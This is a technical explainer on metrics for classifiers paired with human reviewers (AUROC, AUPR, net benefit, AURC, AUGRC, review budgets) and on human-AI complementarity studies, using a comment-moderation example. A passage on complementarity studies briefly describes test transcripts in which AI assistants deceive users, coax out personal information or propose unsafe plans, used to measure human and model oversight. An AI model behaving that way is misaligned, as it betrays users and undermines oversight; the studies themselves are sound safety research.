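
AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of comments flagged)

Both averages are taken over the toxic comments. The prevalence π is the same for every model tested on one dataset, so the difference that matters for comparing models is that only one average divides by the share flagged. That average gives more weight to false positives above a high threshold, because few comments score that high.

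Their second theorem follows from this. They define a mistake as a toxic comment ranked immediately below a harmless one. Correcting any mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but the AUPR rises more if the mistake is nearer the top. The running example has two mistakes, since D ranks just below C and G just below F. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.762. Swapping C and D raises average precision from 0.643 to 0.698, while swapping F and G raises it only to 0.667. Which correction is more useful depends on how many comments the platform removes. Swapping C and D changes what it removes only if it removes the top three, and swapping F and G only if it removes the top six.

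The third theorem concerns groups with different prevalences, such as two language communities on one platform. Suppose the model's scores are well calibrated for the group where toxicity is rarer. As the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the single correction that most improves the AUPR almost certainly lies entirely within the other group. Choosing models by AUPR could therefore favour the community where toxicity is more common.

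McDermott and colleagues first tested this on two simulated groups, one with 5% prevalence and one with 1%. They improved a ranking step by step, choosing each change to raise either the AUROC or the AUPR. Selecting by AUROC helped both groups about equally, while selecting by AUPR favoured the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the test, each step shuffled scores at random 15 times and kept the best result. There, selecting by AUPR made the ranking worse for the 1% group.

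The evidence from real data is weaker. Models trained on four public datasets, with people grouped by sex and by race, gave mixed results where the groups' prevalences were similar. The tilt towards the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation comes from eight comparisons, all with prevalence ratios well below the fivefold ratio in the simulation.

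They still recommend AUPR when false positives are expensive, only the top of the list matters and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are the main worry or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. In their view, the choice depends on where in the ranking errors do the most harm, and can't be made from the rarity of positives alone.

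For problems where only the top of the list matters, Richardson and colleagues prefer a third option, the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 0.1. In their simulations, it separated models that differed at the top of the list, which the full AUROC could not do, and it didn't change with prevalence. But the limit of 0.1 may be far too loose. In their example, a researcher can test 100 of 100,000 antibodies. Even if all 100 were false positives, the false positive rate would be only about 0.001, so most of the measured area would concern antibodies the researcher can't test.

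### Counting costs directly

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against both AUPR and partial AUROC in medicine. They argue that how rare a disease is and how much each kind of error costs are separate facts, and that neither measure handles the costs properly. Their guidance, which appeared in The Lancet Digital Health as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the AUROC, plots of calibration and of the predicted risks, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit:

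net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all cases

Here w is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. It determines the decision threshold t, since w = t/(1 − t). In the ovarian cancer example, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, so w is 1/9 and t is 0.1. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating on everyone. The model's AUROC of 0.91 does not show how small this advantage is at this threshold.

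For the three-score model, net benefit shows when automatic removal is worthwhile. At 1% toxicity, 60 hits outweigh 198 false alarms only if a wrongful removal does less than about 30% of the harm of a missed toxic comment. At 10%, a wrongful removal could do more than three times the harm of a missed toxic comment and the model would still be worth using. When w is 1, net benefit equals the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of flagging nothing. At 1% toxicity, this difference is −0.014.

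Net benefit isn't comparable across prevalences either. A perfect classifier's net benefit equals the prevalence, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls unintuitive. Dividing by the prevalence sets the maximum at 1, but Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object to this because a tool that can help only 1% of patients offers less benefit overall.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, choose the measure based on whether the decisions compete for a fixed number of places. If a hospital has a known number of intensive-care beds, they recommend precision or recall among the patients who get a bed. If the number is uncertain, AUROC or AUPR is suitable. If each decision stands alone, they recommend net benefit when the costs are known, and the Brier score or a similar score when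 they aren't.

If a platform removes only the comments that moderators confirm, its review budget is a quota, and recall within the queue is the natural measure. If the model also removes comments by itself, those decisions don't compete for places in the review queue, so a cost-based measure fits better.

| Measure | What it describes at a fixed review budget |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | How many final decisions are right, if all errors count equally |
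| Joint AUROC | How well the system separates toxic from harmless comments across all decision thresholds |
| Joint AUPR | How free of false alarms the removals are, averaged over levels of recall |
| Recall within the queue | How many toxic comments come down if only reviewers can remove them |
| Net benefit | Whether the removals do more good than harm at a stated cost ratio |

The threshold with the highest F1 can also have the highest error cost. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting a threshold on simulated data with 10% prevalence, where a missed positive cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1 on new data, but it also had the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of positives cost 274 units.

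Net benefit leaves out the cost of reviewers' time, but it can help set a limit on that cost. Suppose a wrongful removal does a quarter of the harm of a missed toxic comment. In the 1% stream, 258 reviews prevent 198 wrongful removals. That is worth as much as catching 49.5 toxic comments, or about 0.19 toxic comments per review. In the 10% stream, 780 reviews prevent 180 wrongful removals, which is worth about 0.06 toxic comments per review. If the cost of a review is equivalent to a tenth of the harm of a missed toxic comment, checking the high-scoring comments is worthwhile only in the 1% stream.

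## Reducing a coverage curve to one number

A coverage curve shows how one combined system performs at every review budget. A benchmark that tests 13 confidence scores on six datasets produces 78 curves, which is too many to compare by eye. Researchers therefore usually report one number for each curve, most often the area under it. The choice of curve and the weight the area gives to each budget can change which system looks best.

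### Areas under the risk curves

The most common of these numbers is the AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) introduced it in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. On a test set of n cases, the AURC is the average of the selective risk at coverages 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and lower is better. The AURC is 0.215 when moderators review the ten comments in order of uncertainty, and 0.164 when they review them in order of toxicity score. C and F tie for the third review in the uncertainty order, so the first figure averages the two possible orders.

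Neither number means much alone, because even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero. The model is wrong about three of the ten comments, so it must make errors whenever it decides more than seven of them. The lowest possible AURC here is 0.065. In a large dataset with error rate r, the minimum is r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The excess AURC subtracts this best value to try to remove the effect of the model's accuracy, but Traub and colleagues point out that accuracy still affects the result. A random ranking has an average AURC of r, so in a large dataset its excess AURC is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). That is about 0.25 for a model that is 70% accurate and 0.05 for one that is 95% accurate, although both rankings are equally useless. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide the excess AURC by that of a random ranking. Their normalised AURC is 0 for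 a perfect ranking and 1, on average, for a random one.

Traub and colleagues proposed the AUGRC in 2024 as a replacement for all of these. It is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, and it lies between 0 and 0.5. Any of these areas can also be computed over only part of the coverage range. Dividing this partial area by the width of its range gives the curve's average value over that range.

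| Measure | How to calculate it | Uncertainty ranking | Toxicity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | Average selective risk over coverages 0.1 to 1 | 0.215 | 0.164 |
| Excess AURC | AURC − 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Normalised AURC | Excess AURC / 0.235 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| AUGRC | Area under generalized risk | 0.140 | 0.105 |
| Partial AUGRC | The same for coverages 0.8 to 1, divided by 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.275 |

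### AUGRC as average joint accuracy

With a perfect reviewer, the only wrong decisions left are the model's errors on the cases it keeps. Generalized risk divides those errors by the number of all cases, so at every budget it equals 1 − joint accuracy. The area under a curve that runs from 0 to 1 is the curve's average height. Therefore

1 − AUGRC = joint accuracy averaged over all review budgets from 0 to 1, each weighted equally.

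This average is 0.86 for the uncertainty ranking and 0.895 for the toxicity ranking.

Researchers used this area before it had its current name. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, plotted a model's error rate as a perfect reviewer replaced the model's most uncertain predictions. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) plotted the same curve and used the area under it to score both a model's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates.

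The earlier table of coverage curves lists the uncertainty ranking's generalized risk after each number of reviews. Averaging over the tie raises the value after three reviews from 0.20 to 0.25. If we then join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.1 × (0.30/2 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.14.

Traub and colleagues also derive the AUGRC from the model's accuracy (acc) and the failure AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one:

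AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

The uncertainty ranking has a failure AUROC of 0.548, so the formula gives 0.452 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3² = 0.095 + 0.045, which is again 0.14. A perfect ranking would still have an AUGRC of 0.045, because some errors remain whenever the budget is smaller than the error rate. The mistakes in this ranking add the other 0.095.

If several review scores rank the predictions of one model, accuracy is the same for all of them, so the formula implies that the AUGRC puts them in the same order as the failure AUROC. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, confirmed the formula on their own data to within 0.00001 and concluded that the AUGRC can't serve as an independent check on such a comparison. The AUGRC adds information only when the models differ in accuracy.

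Malinin and Gales's ratio is also equivalent. They divide the area between the random and actual curves by the area between the random and perfect curves. For ordinary classification errors, the ratio equals 2 × failure AUROC − 1, which is 0.10 for the uncertainty ranking and 0.43 for the toxicity ranking.

The area under some coverage curves can be larger for a less accurate model. *Shifts* (2021) treats confidence as a detector of acceptable predictions, plots the detector's F1 against the share of cases accepted, and reports that better models have a larger area under this curve. But according to Traub and colleagues' derivation, the area shrinks as accuracy rises above about 56%, even with a perfect ranking. A model that is 56% accurate and ranks its errors perfectly scores 0.71, while a model that makes no errors scores 0.61.

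### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

An error adds to selective risk at every coverage where the model decides that case, and it adds more when the model decides fewer cases. If the model's most confident prediction is wrong, selective risk is 1 when the model decides only that case, at least 1/2 when it decides two cases, and at least 1/3 when it decides three.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of each error. In a large dataset, if a share G of the cases have lower confidence than an error, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in the AURC and G in the AUGRC.

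| Share of cases with lower confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.00 |

Traub and colleagues illustrate the effect with three invented rankings of 20 predictions. Two have the same accuracy and the same failure AUROC but different AURCs. The third has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than both, yet its AURC is better than the worse of theirs. A similar case is easy to construct. In the table, position 1 is the most confident prediction and position 20 the least.

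| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

The error at position 1 accounts for 0.180 of the top row's AURC of 0.182. A model with three errors in the middle of its ranking has a better AURC than a model with one error at each end, but it has the worst AUGRC.

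Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times and ordered the scores by average rank. The top three differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets.

Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. On the original test sets, with the same training settings for both measures, the same three scores ranked highest under AURC and AUGRC on four of the six datasets. A new score entered the top three only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two sets of small images. The larger number in the main result may partly reflect reordering within the top three, the resampling, or the use of separate settings for each measure in some methods.

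On CIFAR-10, a handful of images changed how two confidence scores ranked. One score came from Deep Gamblers, a training method that lets a network hold back part of its "bet" when it is unsure. The other was the entropy of predictions averaged with MC Dropout. The Deep Gamblers model was more accurate and had the higher failure AUROC, but its score ranked eighth by AURC, while the MC Dropout score ranked fifth. By AUGRC, the Deep Gamblers score ranked third and the MC Dropout score seventh.

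The few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images that caused the peaks in the risk–coverage curve described earlier also caused the reversal. On a test set of 10,000 images, an error at the very top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. If the image is mislabelled, the prediction counted as an error may be correct.

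*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC as its main summary because it gives extra weight to confident errors, which stay accepted while the system rejects less confident predictions. Ranking the paper's methods by AUGRC instead gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). The extra weight makes sense for a system that will decide only its few surest cases, but less sense for a platform whose model decides 95% of comments, because a confident error there does no more harm than any other error that moderators don't review.

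### How the calculation affects the result

Two papers can report different areas for the same curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the risk–coverage curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, from 1/n to 1. For the uncertainty ranking of the ten comments, this method gives an AURC of 0.222 instead of 0.215.

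The AUGRC has a similar ambiguity. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the curve's points with straight lines and averages over ties, which gives 0.14 in the example. Averaging the generalized risk at coverages 0.1 to 1 gives 0.155, which is higher by the model's error rate divided by 2n. This difference is the same for every ranking of one model's predictions, but it can reverse a close comparison between two models with different accuracies. Both ambiguities shrink as the test set grows.

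Combining several test sets can cause a larger difference in AURC. The Pap smear study split its data into five parts and calibrated the model's confidence separately for each. A confidence of 0.9 in one part therefore didn't mean the same as 0.9 in another. The AURC of the combined predictions can differ considerably from the average of the five separate AURCs, so the study based its conclusions on the separate values.

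The AURC is also a biased estimate. The correct weight of an error depends on its position among all the cases the model might see, but a test set gives only its position among n cases. The largest weight an error can have is 5.2 with 100 cases and 9.8 with 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual AURC formula nevertheless approaches the true value as the sample size n grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). They tested this by splitting test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's AURC with that of the whole set. Larger batches gave steadily smaller gaps.

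A simpler substitute, SELE, did worse in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Franc and colleagues had designed it to approximate the AURC and be easier to use in training. It was consistently too low, and larger batches didn't reliably bring it closer to the AURC. Doubling it, which Franc and colleagues had also proposed, usually made it too high.

Comparing AUGRCs also takes more labelled cases than comparing accuracies. If two models give the same verdict on a comment, its true label can't affect which model is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because the models may rank the comment differently. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling only the cases on which the models disagreed always settled which model was more accurate but never which had the lower AUGRC. Even the smallest set of labels that would settle the AUGRC comparison, identified with hindsight,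 averaged about 57% of the test set.

Finding a nearly best confidence score takes fewer labels than finding the best one. In ten comparisons of confidence scores for image classifiers, finding the best score took 68–91% of 10,000 labels, while finding one whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best took 50–67%.

### What the AUGRC hides

The AUGRC corrects the weights of individual errors but still gives every budget equal weight. Franc and colleagues describe the AURC as the expected performance of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random, and the same is true of the AUGRC. For a platform with 10,000 comments and time to review 500, 95% of the weight would be on budgets of more than 500 reviews.

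In the ten-comment example, equal weighting favours the wrong queue. Random review has an average AUGRC of 0.15, so the uncertainty ranking, at 0.14, appears slightly better than random. The ranking compares less favourably on joint accuracy at each budget.

| Comments reviewed | Uncertainty ranking | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
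| 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A platform with time for four reviews or fewer would do better with random review. The uncertainty ranking has the better average only because it performs better at budgets of 50% or more.

The curves for the two rankings of 20 predictions cross in the same way. The first review corrects an error if the errors are at positions 1 and 20, but the first nine reviews correct nothing if they are at positions 10 and 11. The first ranking therefore leaves one error instead of two at any budget from 5% to 45%. The two rankings have the same AUGRC, but the first has a worse AURC, more than twice as high as the second's.

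Jiang and colleagues found such a disagreement in real data when they tested software that matches disease names in text to entries in a medical vocabulary. One confidence score was the top candidate's matching score, and the other was its lead over the runner-up. The lead had the better AUGRC, 0.102 against 0.113. But when the software answered only its most confident 10% of cases, its answers were 8.2 percentage points more accurate with the matching score than with the lead. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 17.5 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

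A good average doesn't guarantee good results at every budget. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) first presents a low area under the selective-risk curve as a sign that a policy is safe at any coverage. It then notes that a policy can have a low area because it does well at coverages of 50–70%, yet still be worse than its rivals at 80%.

The AUGRC also assumes perfect review. If the moderator who misjudges only D works through the toxicity ranking, average joint accuracy over all budgets is 0.83, not the 0.895 that the AUGRC implies. Neither average shows that, with this moderator, joint accuracy is as high after three reviews as after ten.

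Medical imaging studies still report these areas without modelling the doctors. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC, and doesn't count images sent to radiologists as correct or diagnosed. Reading 1 − AUGRC from such a study as a clinic's accuracy would add an assumption about the radiologists.

### Partial areas in the ovarian study

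Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some budgets are irrelevant. Konuk and colleagues had already used partial areas in their study of ovarian ultrasound, arguing that AURC treats all deferral rates alike when only some matter in practice. Each of their areas runs from a minimum coverage of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 up to 1. They integrated joint F1, so the areas also reflect the doctors' mistakes.

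Here are two of their seven methods on patients from familiar centres.

| | Temperature scaling | SVGD |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with the highest joint F1 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| F1 of the model alone | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Area from coverage 0.5 to 1 | 0.394 | 0.388 |
| The same divided by 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Area from coverage 0.9 to 1 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| The same divided by 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Over the wider range, the two methods' average F1 scores differ by about one point, although the methods perform best at very different coverages. A hospital that saw only the averages might treat the methods as interchangeable and plan for the wrong number of doctors.

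The areas over the narrow range are easy to misread for a different reason. The range has width 0.1, so the area can't exceed 0.1. The areas for all seven methods run from 0.071 to 0.075, and dividing by 0.1 gives average F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.75, a spread of four points. Without that division, performance looks terrible and the differences between methods look negligible.

These averages still look slightly too low. Temperature scaling has an F1 of 0.787 when the model decides everything and peaks at a coverage of 0.95, so an average of 0.75 between 0.9 and 1 would require a sharp dip. The averages for the other six methods are also 4–7% below the F1 of the model alone. Perhaps the calculation covered a slightly narrower range. Dividing by 0.095 instead of 0.1 would give 0.79 for temperature scaling and 0.75 for SVGD, which fits the curves better.

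The study also shows that AURC can be a poor guide to a joint system's performance. SWAG, which averages over many versions of a network, had the best AURC of the seven methods, 0.067 compared with 0.077 for temperature scaling. But temperature scaling had a slightly larger partial area from 0.5 to 1, 0.394 compared with 0.390. With 278 patients, that lead is too small to establish which method is better, but SWAG's clear advantage in AURC didn't carry over to the results with doctors.

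### The case for a single number

Researchers who develop new methods often have no particular hospital or platform in mind. Traub and colleagues argue that evaluating such methods at one budget would be arbitrary, much like judging an ordinary classifier by its sensitivity at a single specificity. The method that performs best at that budget could do worse than its competitors at most others. Using the area under the curve at least prevents researchers from picking the budget that makes their own method look best.

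Tuning also needs a single number to optimise. In 2023, Cattelan and Silva used AURC to adjust the confidence scores of 84 pretrained image classifiers without retraining them. Rescaling each network's outputs before calculating its confidence reduced normalised AURC by up to 62%. After tuning, the classifiers' selective prediction performance depended almost entirely on their accuracy. Much of the earlier difference between them had therefore come from poor confidence scores that were easy to fix.

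Zhou and colleagues trained networks to minimise an estimate of the AURC directly. ResNet18, a small image network, had an AURC of 0.0447 on CIFAR-10 after this training, compared with 0.0497 after the same amount of further training with the usual loss.

These successes support using an area under the curve to develop methods. An organisation about to deploy a method usually knows more about its requirements and can choose a number that reflects them.

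One option is to fix the required accuracy and report what share of cases the model can decide. In Cattelan and Silva's tests, one image classifier could decide 61.9% of cases with an error rate of 2%, and another only 36.2%. A third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, couldn't reach a 2% error rate at any coverage until they tuned its confidence score. It could then decide 55.3% of cases.

Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, take a similar approach to software that outlines tumours on scans. They accept that AURC is suitable for general comparisons, but a clinic can't use it to work out how many outlines are safe to use without review. They instead set a limit on poor outlines that go unreviewed, such as 5%, and report how many good ones the software can approve. In one example, this was at least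 27% of cases, with 95% confidence.

Rimez and colleagues describe their risk limit as 5% of the automated outlines, but their formula divides by all cases, so it limits generalized risk. If 27% of cases are good outlines that skip review and 5% are poor outlines that skip it, the selective risk, which divides by only the automated cases, is about 16%.

### Weighting budgets by expected use

An organisation that knows roughly how many reviews it will have time for can also weight the average by how often it expects each budget to occur. Suppose a platform receives ten comments a day, and its moderators have time for one review on 20% of days, two on 50% and three on 30%. With the toxicity ranking, joint accuracy at those budgets is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.81.

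| Review order | All budgets weighted equally (1 − AUGRC) | Weighted by expected budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.860 | 0.715 |
| Random, on average | 0.850 | 0.763 |
| Toxicity score | 0.895 | 0.810 |
| Errors first | 0.955 | 0.910 |

Uncertainty review and random review swap ranks. Uncertainty review improves on the model's own accuracy of 0.7 by less than two points, which is not visible from the AUGRC.

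Weighting each model error by the probability that moderators won't reach it gives the same result. In the uncertainty ranking, they never reach G or B with three reviews or fewer. They reach C only on days with three reviews, and then half the time because of the tie, so they miss it with probability 0.85. The expected number of errors is 1 + 1 + 0.85 = 2.85 out of ten comments, and joint accuracy is again 0.715. The AUGRC is the special case in which every budget is equally likely.

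Weighted averages can account for reviewers' mistakes by using their actual decisions to calculate joint accuracy at each budget. The moderator who misjudges D still gets 0.81 with the toxicity ranking, because D is fourth in the queue and the platform never has time for four reviews. The same mistake lowers the average over all budgets from 0.895 to 0.83, even though it makes no difference to this platform.

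On a real platform, the budget often changes because the number of comments changes. Moderators who can check 500 comments a day have a budget of 10% on a day with 5,000 comments and 2.5% on a day with 20,000. An estimate of the share of all comments decided correctly should give the busy day four times the weight of the quiet one. Weighting the days equally would make the system look better than it is, because accuracy tends to be lowest on the busiest days.

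The weights are a forecast and may be wrong, so the calculation is worth repeating with other plausible budgets. If the platform hired enough moderators to make five, six or seven reviews a day equally likely, the uncertainty and toxicity rankings would both average 0.93 and random review would average 0.88. The choice between uncertainty and random review therefore depends on the hiring plan, but the toxicity ranking is at least as good as either under both forecasts.

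## When the reviewers make mistakes

Most of the curves so far assume that every reviewed case ends up correctly labelled. Studies with real reviewers find smaller gains, and sometimes none. The gain depends on how accurately reviewers label the particular cases they receive, and the way the system passes cases to them can change that accuracy.

### A fact-checking study with measured raters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a combined system on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as the right answer. The model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned to search the web for evidence, checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of results that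 agreed with that verdict. The reviewers were 475 people recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings from them.

The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%, so having people review sentences at random would have lowered the system's accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Passing those sentences to people raised joint accuracy to 89.3%, better than either the model or the people alone.

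The formula for fallible reviewers reproduces this result. The review budget is 280/1,918, or 0.146, so

joint accuracy = 0.877 + 0.146 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.893.

A perfect reviewer of the same 280 sentences would have added 5.8 points (0.146 × 0.395), bringing joint accuracy to 93.5%. The real raters added 1.6 points, a little over a quarter as much.

Using the raters' overall accuracy of 80.6% in the formula would have predicted a gain of 2.9 points, nearly twice the actual gain, because the sentences on which the model was least confident were also harder than average for people. The reported figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, people were right about 82% of the time and the model about 92%. A much larger review budget would therefore have undone the gain, and reviewing everything would have brought joint accuracy down to 80.6%.

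### The ceiling on choosing cases

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on a wider range of problems. They drew questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving the user. They left one source out of the deferral analysis because the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 questions to set up the system and the other 952 to test it. At least three people recruited online answered each question.

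On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best combined system reached 69.3%. The joint results show why it improved so little on the model alone.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 |

Sending a question to people corrects the final answer for only the 85 questions in the top right cell, or 8.9% of the total. It replaces a right answer with a wrong one for the 266 in the bottom left cell, and makes no difference to accuracy for the other 601. Even with unlimited reviews, a rule that always chose the right answer when either the model or the people had it would get 390 + 266 + 85 = 741 questions right, or 77.8%. A perfect reviewer could have corrected all 296 of the model's errors.

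The gain from 68.9% to 69.3% is a net improvement of four questions. The system passed only nine of the 85 useful questions to people, so it must also have gotten about five questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. A gain that small could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% probability of detecting it.

Confidence was a poor guide to the 85 questions because they weren't the ones on which the model was least confident.

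| Who was right | Questions | Model's mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

If the model's least confident answers are reviewed first, reviewers start with questions that people can't answer either. Sending enough questions to review to reach most of the 85 also sends many that only the model gets right. Xu and colleagues tried every possible confidence cutoff on the test questions, and the best one, chosen with hindsight, gave 69.5%.

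The problem was worst on the deception transcripts, where people had to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The failure AUROC there was about 0.5, so the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. These transcripts made up less than a fifth of the test questions but included 28 of the 85 that only people got right. In one set, people caught assistants that tried to coax personal information out of the user, while the model caught suspicious links. A rule based on the kind of threat might therefore choose better than one based on confidence, although these patterns come from a handful of cases.

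The 77.8% ceiling is specific to these participants and this model. The participants weren't specialists, and experts would probably have corrected more of the model's errors on the science questions.

In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (October 2026) found a higher ceiling on combined accuracy but no better way to reach it. They gave 3,957 questions to groups of three people and to two newer models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and judging whether a model was lying. People were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, which they call the opportunity, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%, which they call the risk. Always choosing whichever was right would give an accuracy of 65.3% + 12.7%,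 or 78.0%.

Such a choice can improve on the better of the two sources by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each one, they counted only the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which should have inflated the results. The combined systems were still, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source.

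### Correlated errors

The ceiling depends on whether people and the model make the same mistakes, as well as on how many each makes. In the ten-comment example, the model is wrong about B, C and G, and the moderator is wrong only about D, so choosing the right source for each comment would make all ten decisions correct. A second moderator who misjudges only G is just as accurate, at 0.9. But the model also gets G wrong, so the ceiling with this moderator is 0.9, the same as letting the moderator decide everything.

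If the model and the people are equally accurate, a simple formula gives the share of cases that only the people get right. With accuracy a and a correlation r between the two sets of errors,

opportunity = a × (1 − a) × (1 − r).

| Accuracy of each | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

A correlation of 0 means that people are as likely to err when the model is wrong as when it is right. In practice, people and models tend to err together because some cases are hard for both. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right on 59% of the questions that the model got right but on only 29% of those it got wrong, or 85 of 296. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on about half of those 296 questions, or 148.

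The fact-checking study benefited from a much weaker link between human and model errors than in Xu and colleagues' study. On its 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters working without help were right 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. On the low-confidence questions in Xu and colleagues' study, people were right 43.5% and 19.3% of the time. People could therefore correct most of the model's errors in the fact-checking study, but fewer than one in five in Xu and colleagues' study.

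Even so, people may be more useful partners for a model than a second model would be. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Choosing perfectly between a person's answer and a model's would have given an accuracy of 78–79% on the test questions, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between the two models' answers.

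A lower correlation raises the ceiling, but a system that relies on confidence may not benefit until the correlation is low enough. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold above which no method of combining answers by confidence can achieve complementarity. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, the threshold is a correlation of 0.8, and it falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. The formula is exact only for partners who do little better than guessing, so 0.8 is a rough guide. The falling threshold is consistent with the table, where the opportunity shrinks as both partners improve.

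### Assistance and shared mistakes

Showing reviewers the model's work is an obvious way to make them more accurate. Whether this helps a combined system depends on what they see, because reviewers who copy the model's answer also copy its errors.

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance, each with its own group of raters. Without assistance, individual raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Only one form of assistance raised this significantly, to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and the quotations the model had selected, but not the model's reasoning or verdict.

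With these quotations, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly, and didn't fall on those it had judged wrongly. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but significantly lowered it where the model was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts.

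The researchers then collected more evidence-assisted ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and joint accuracy reached 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

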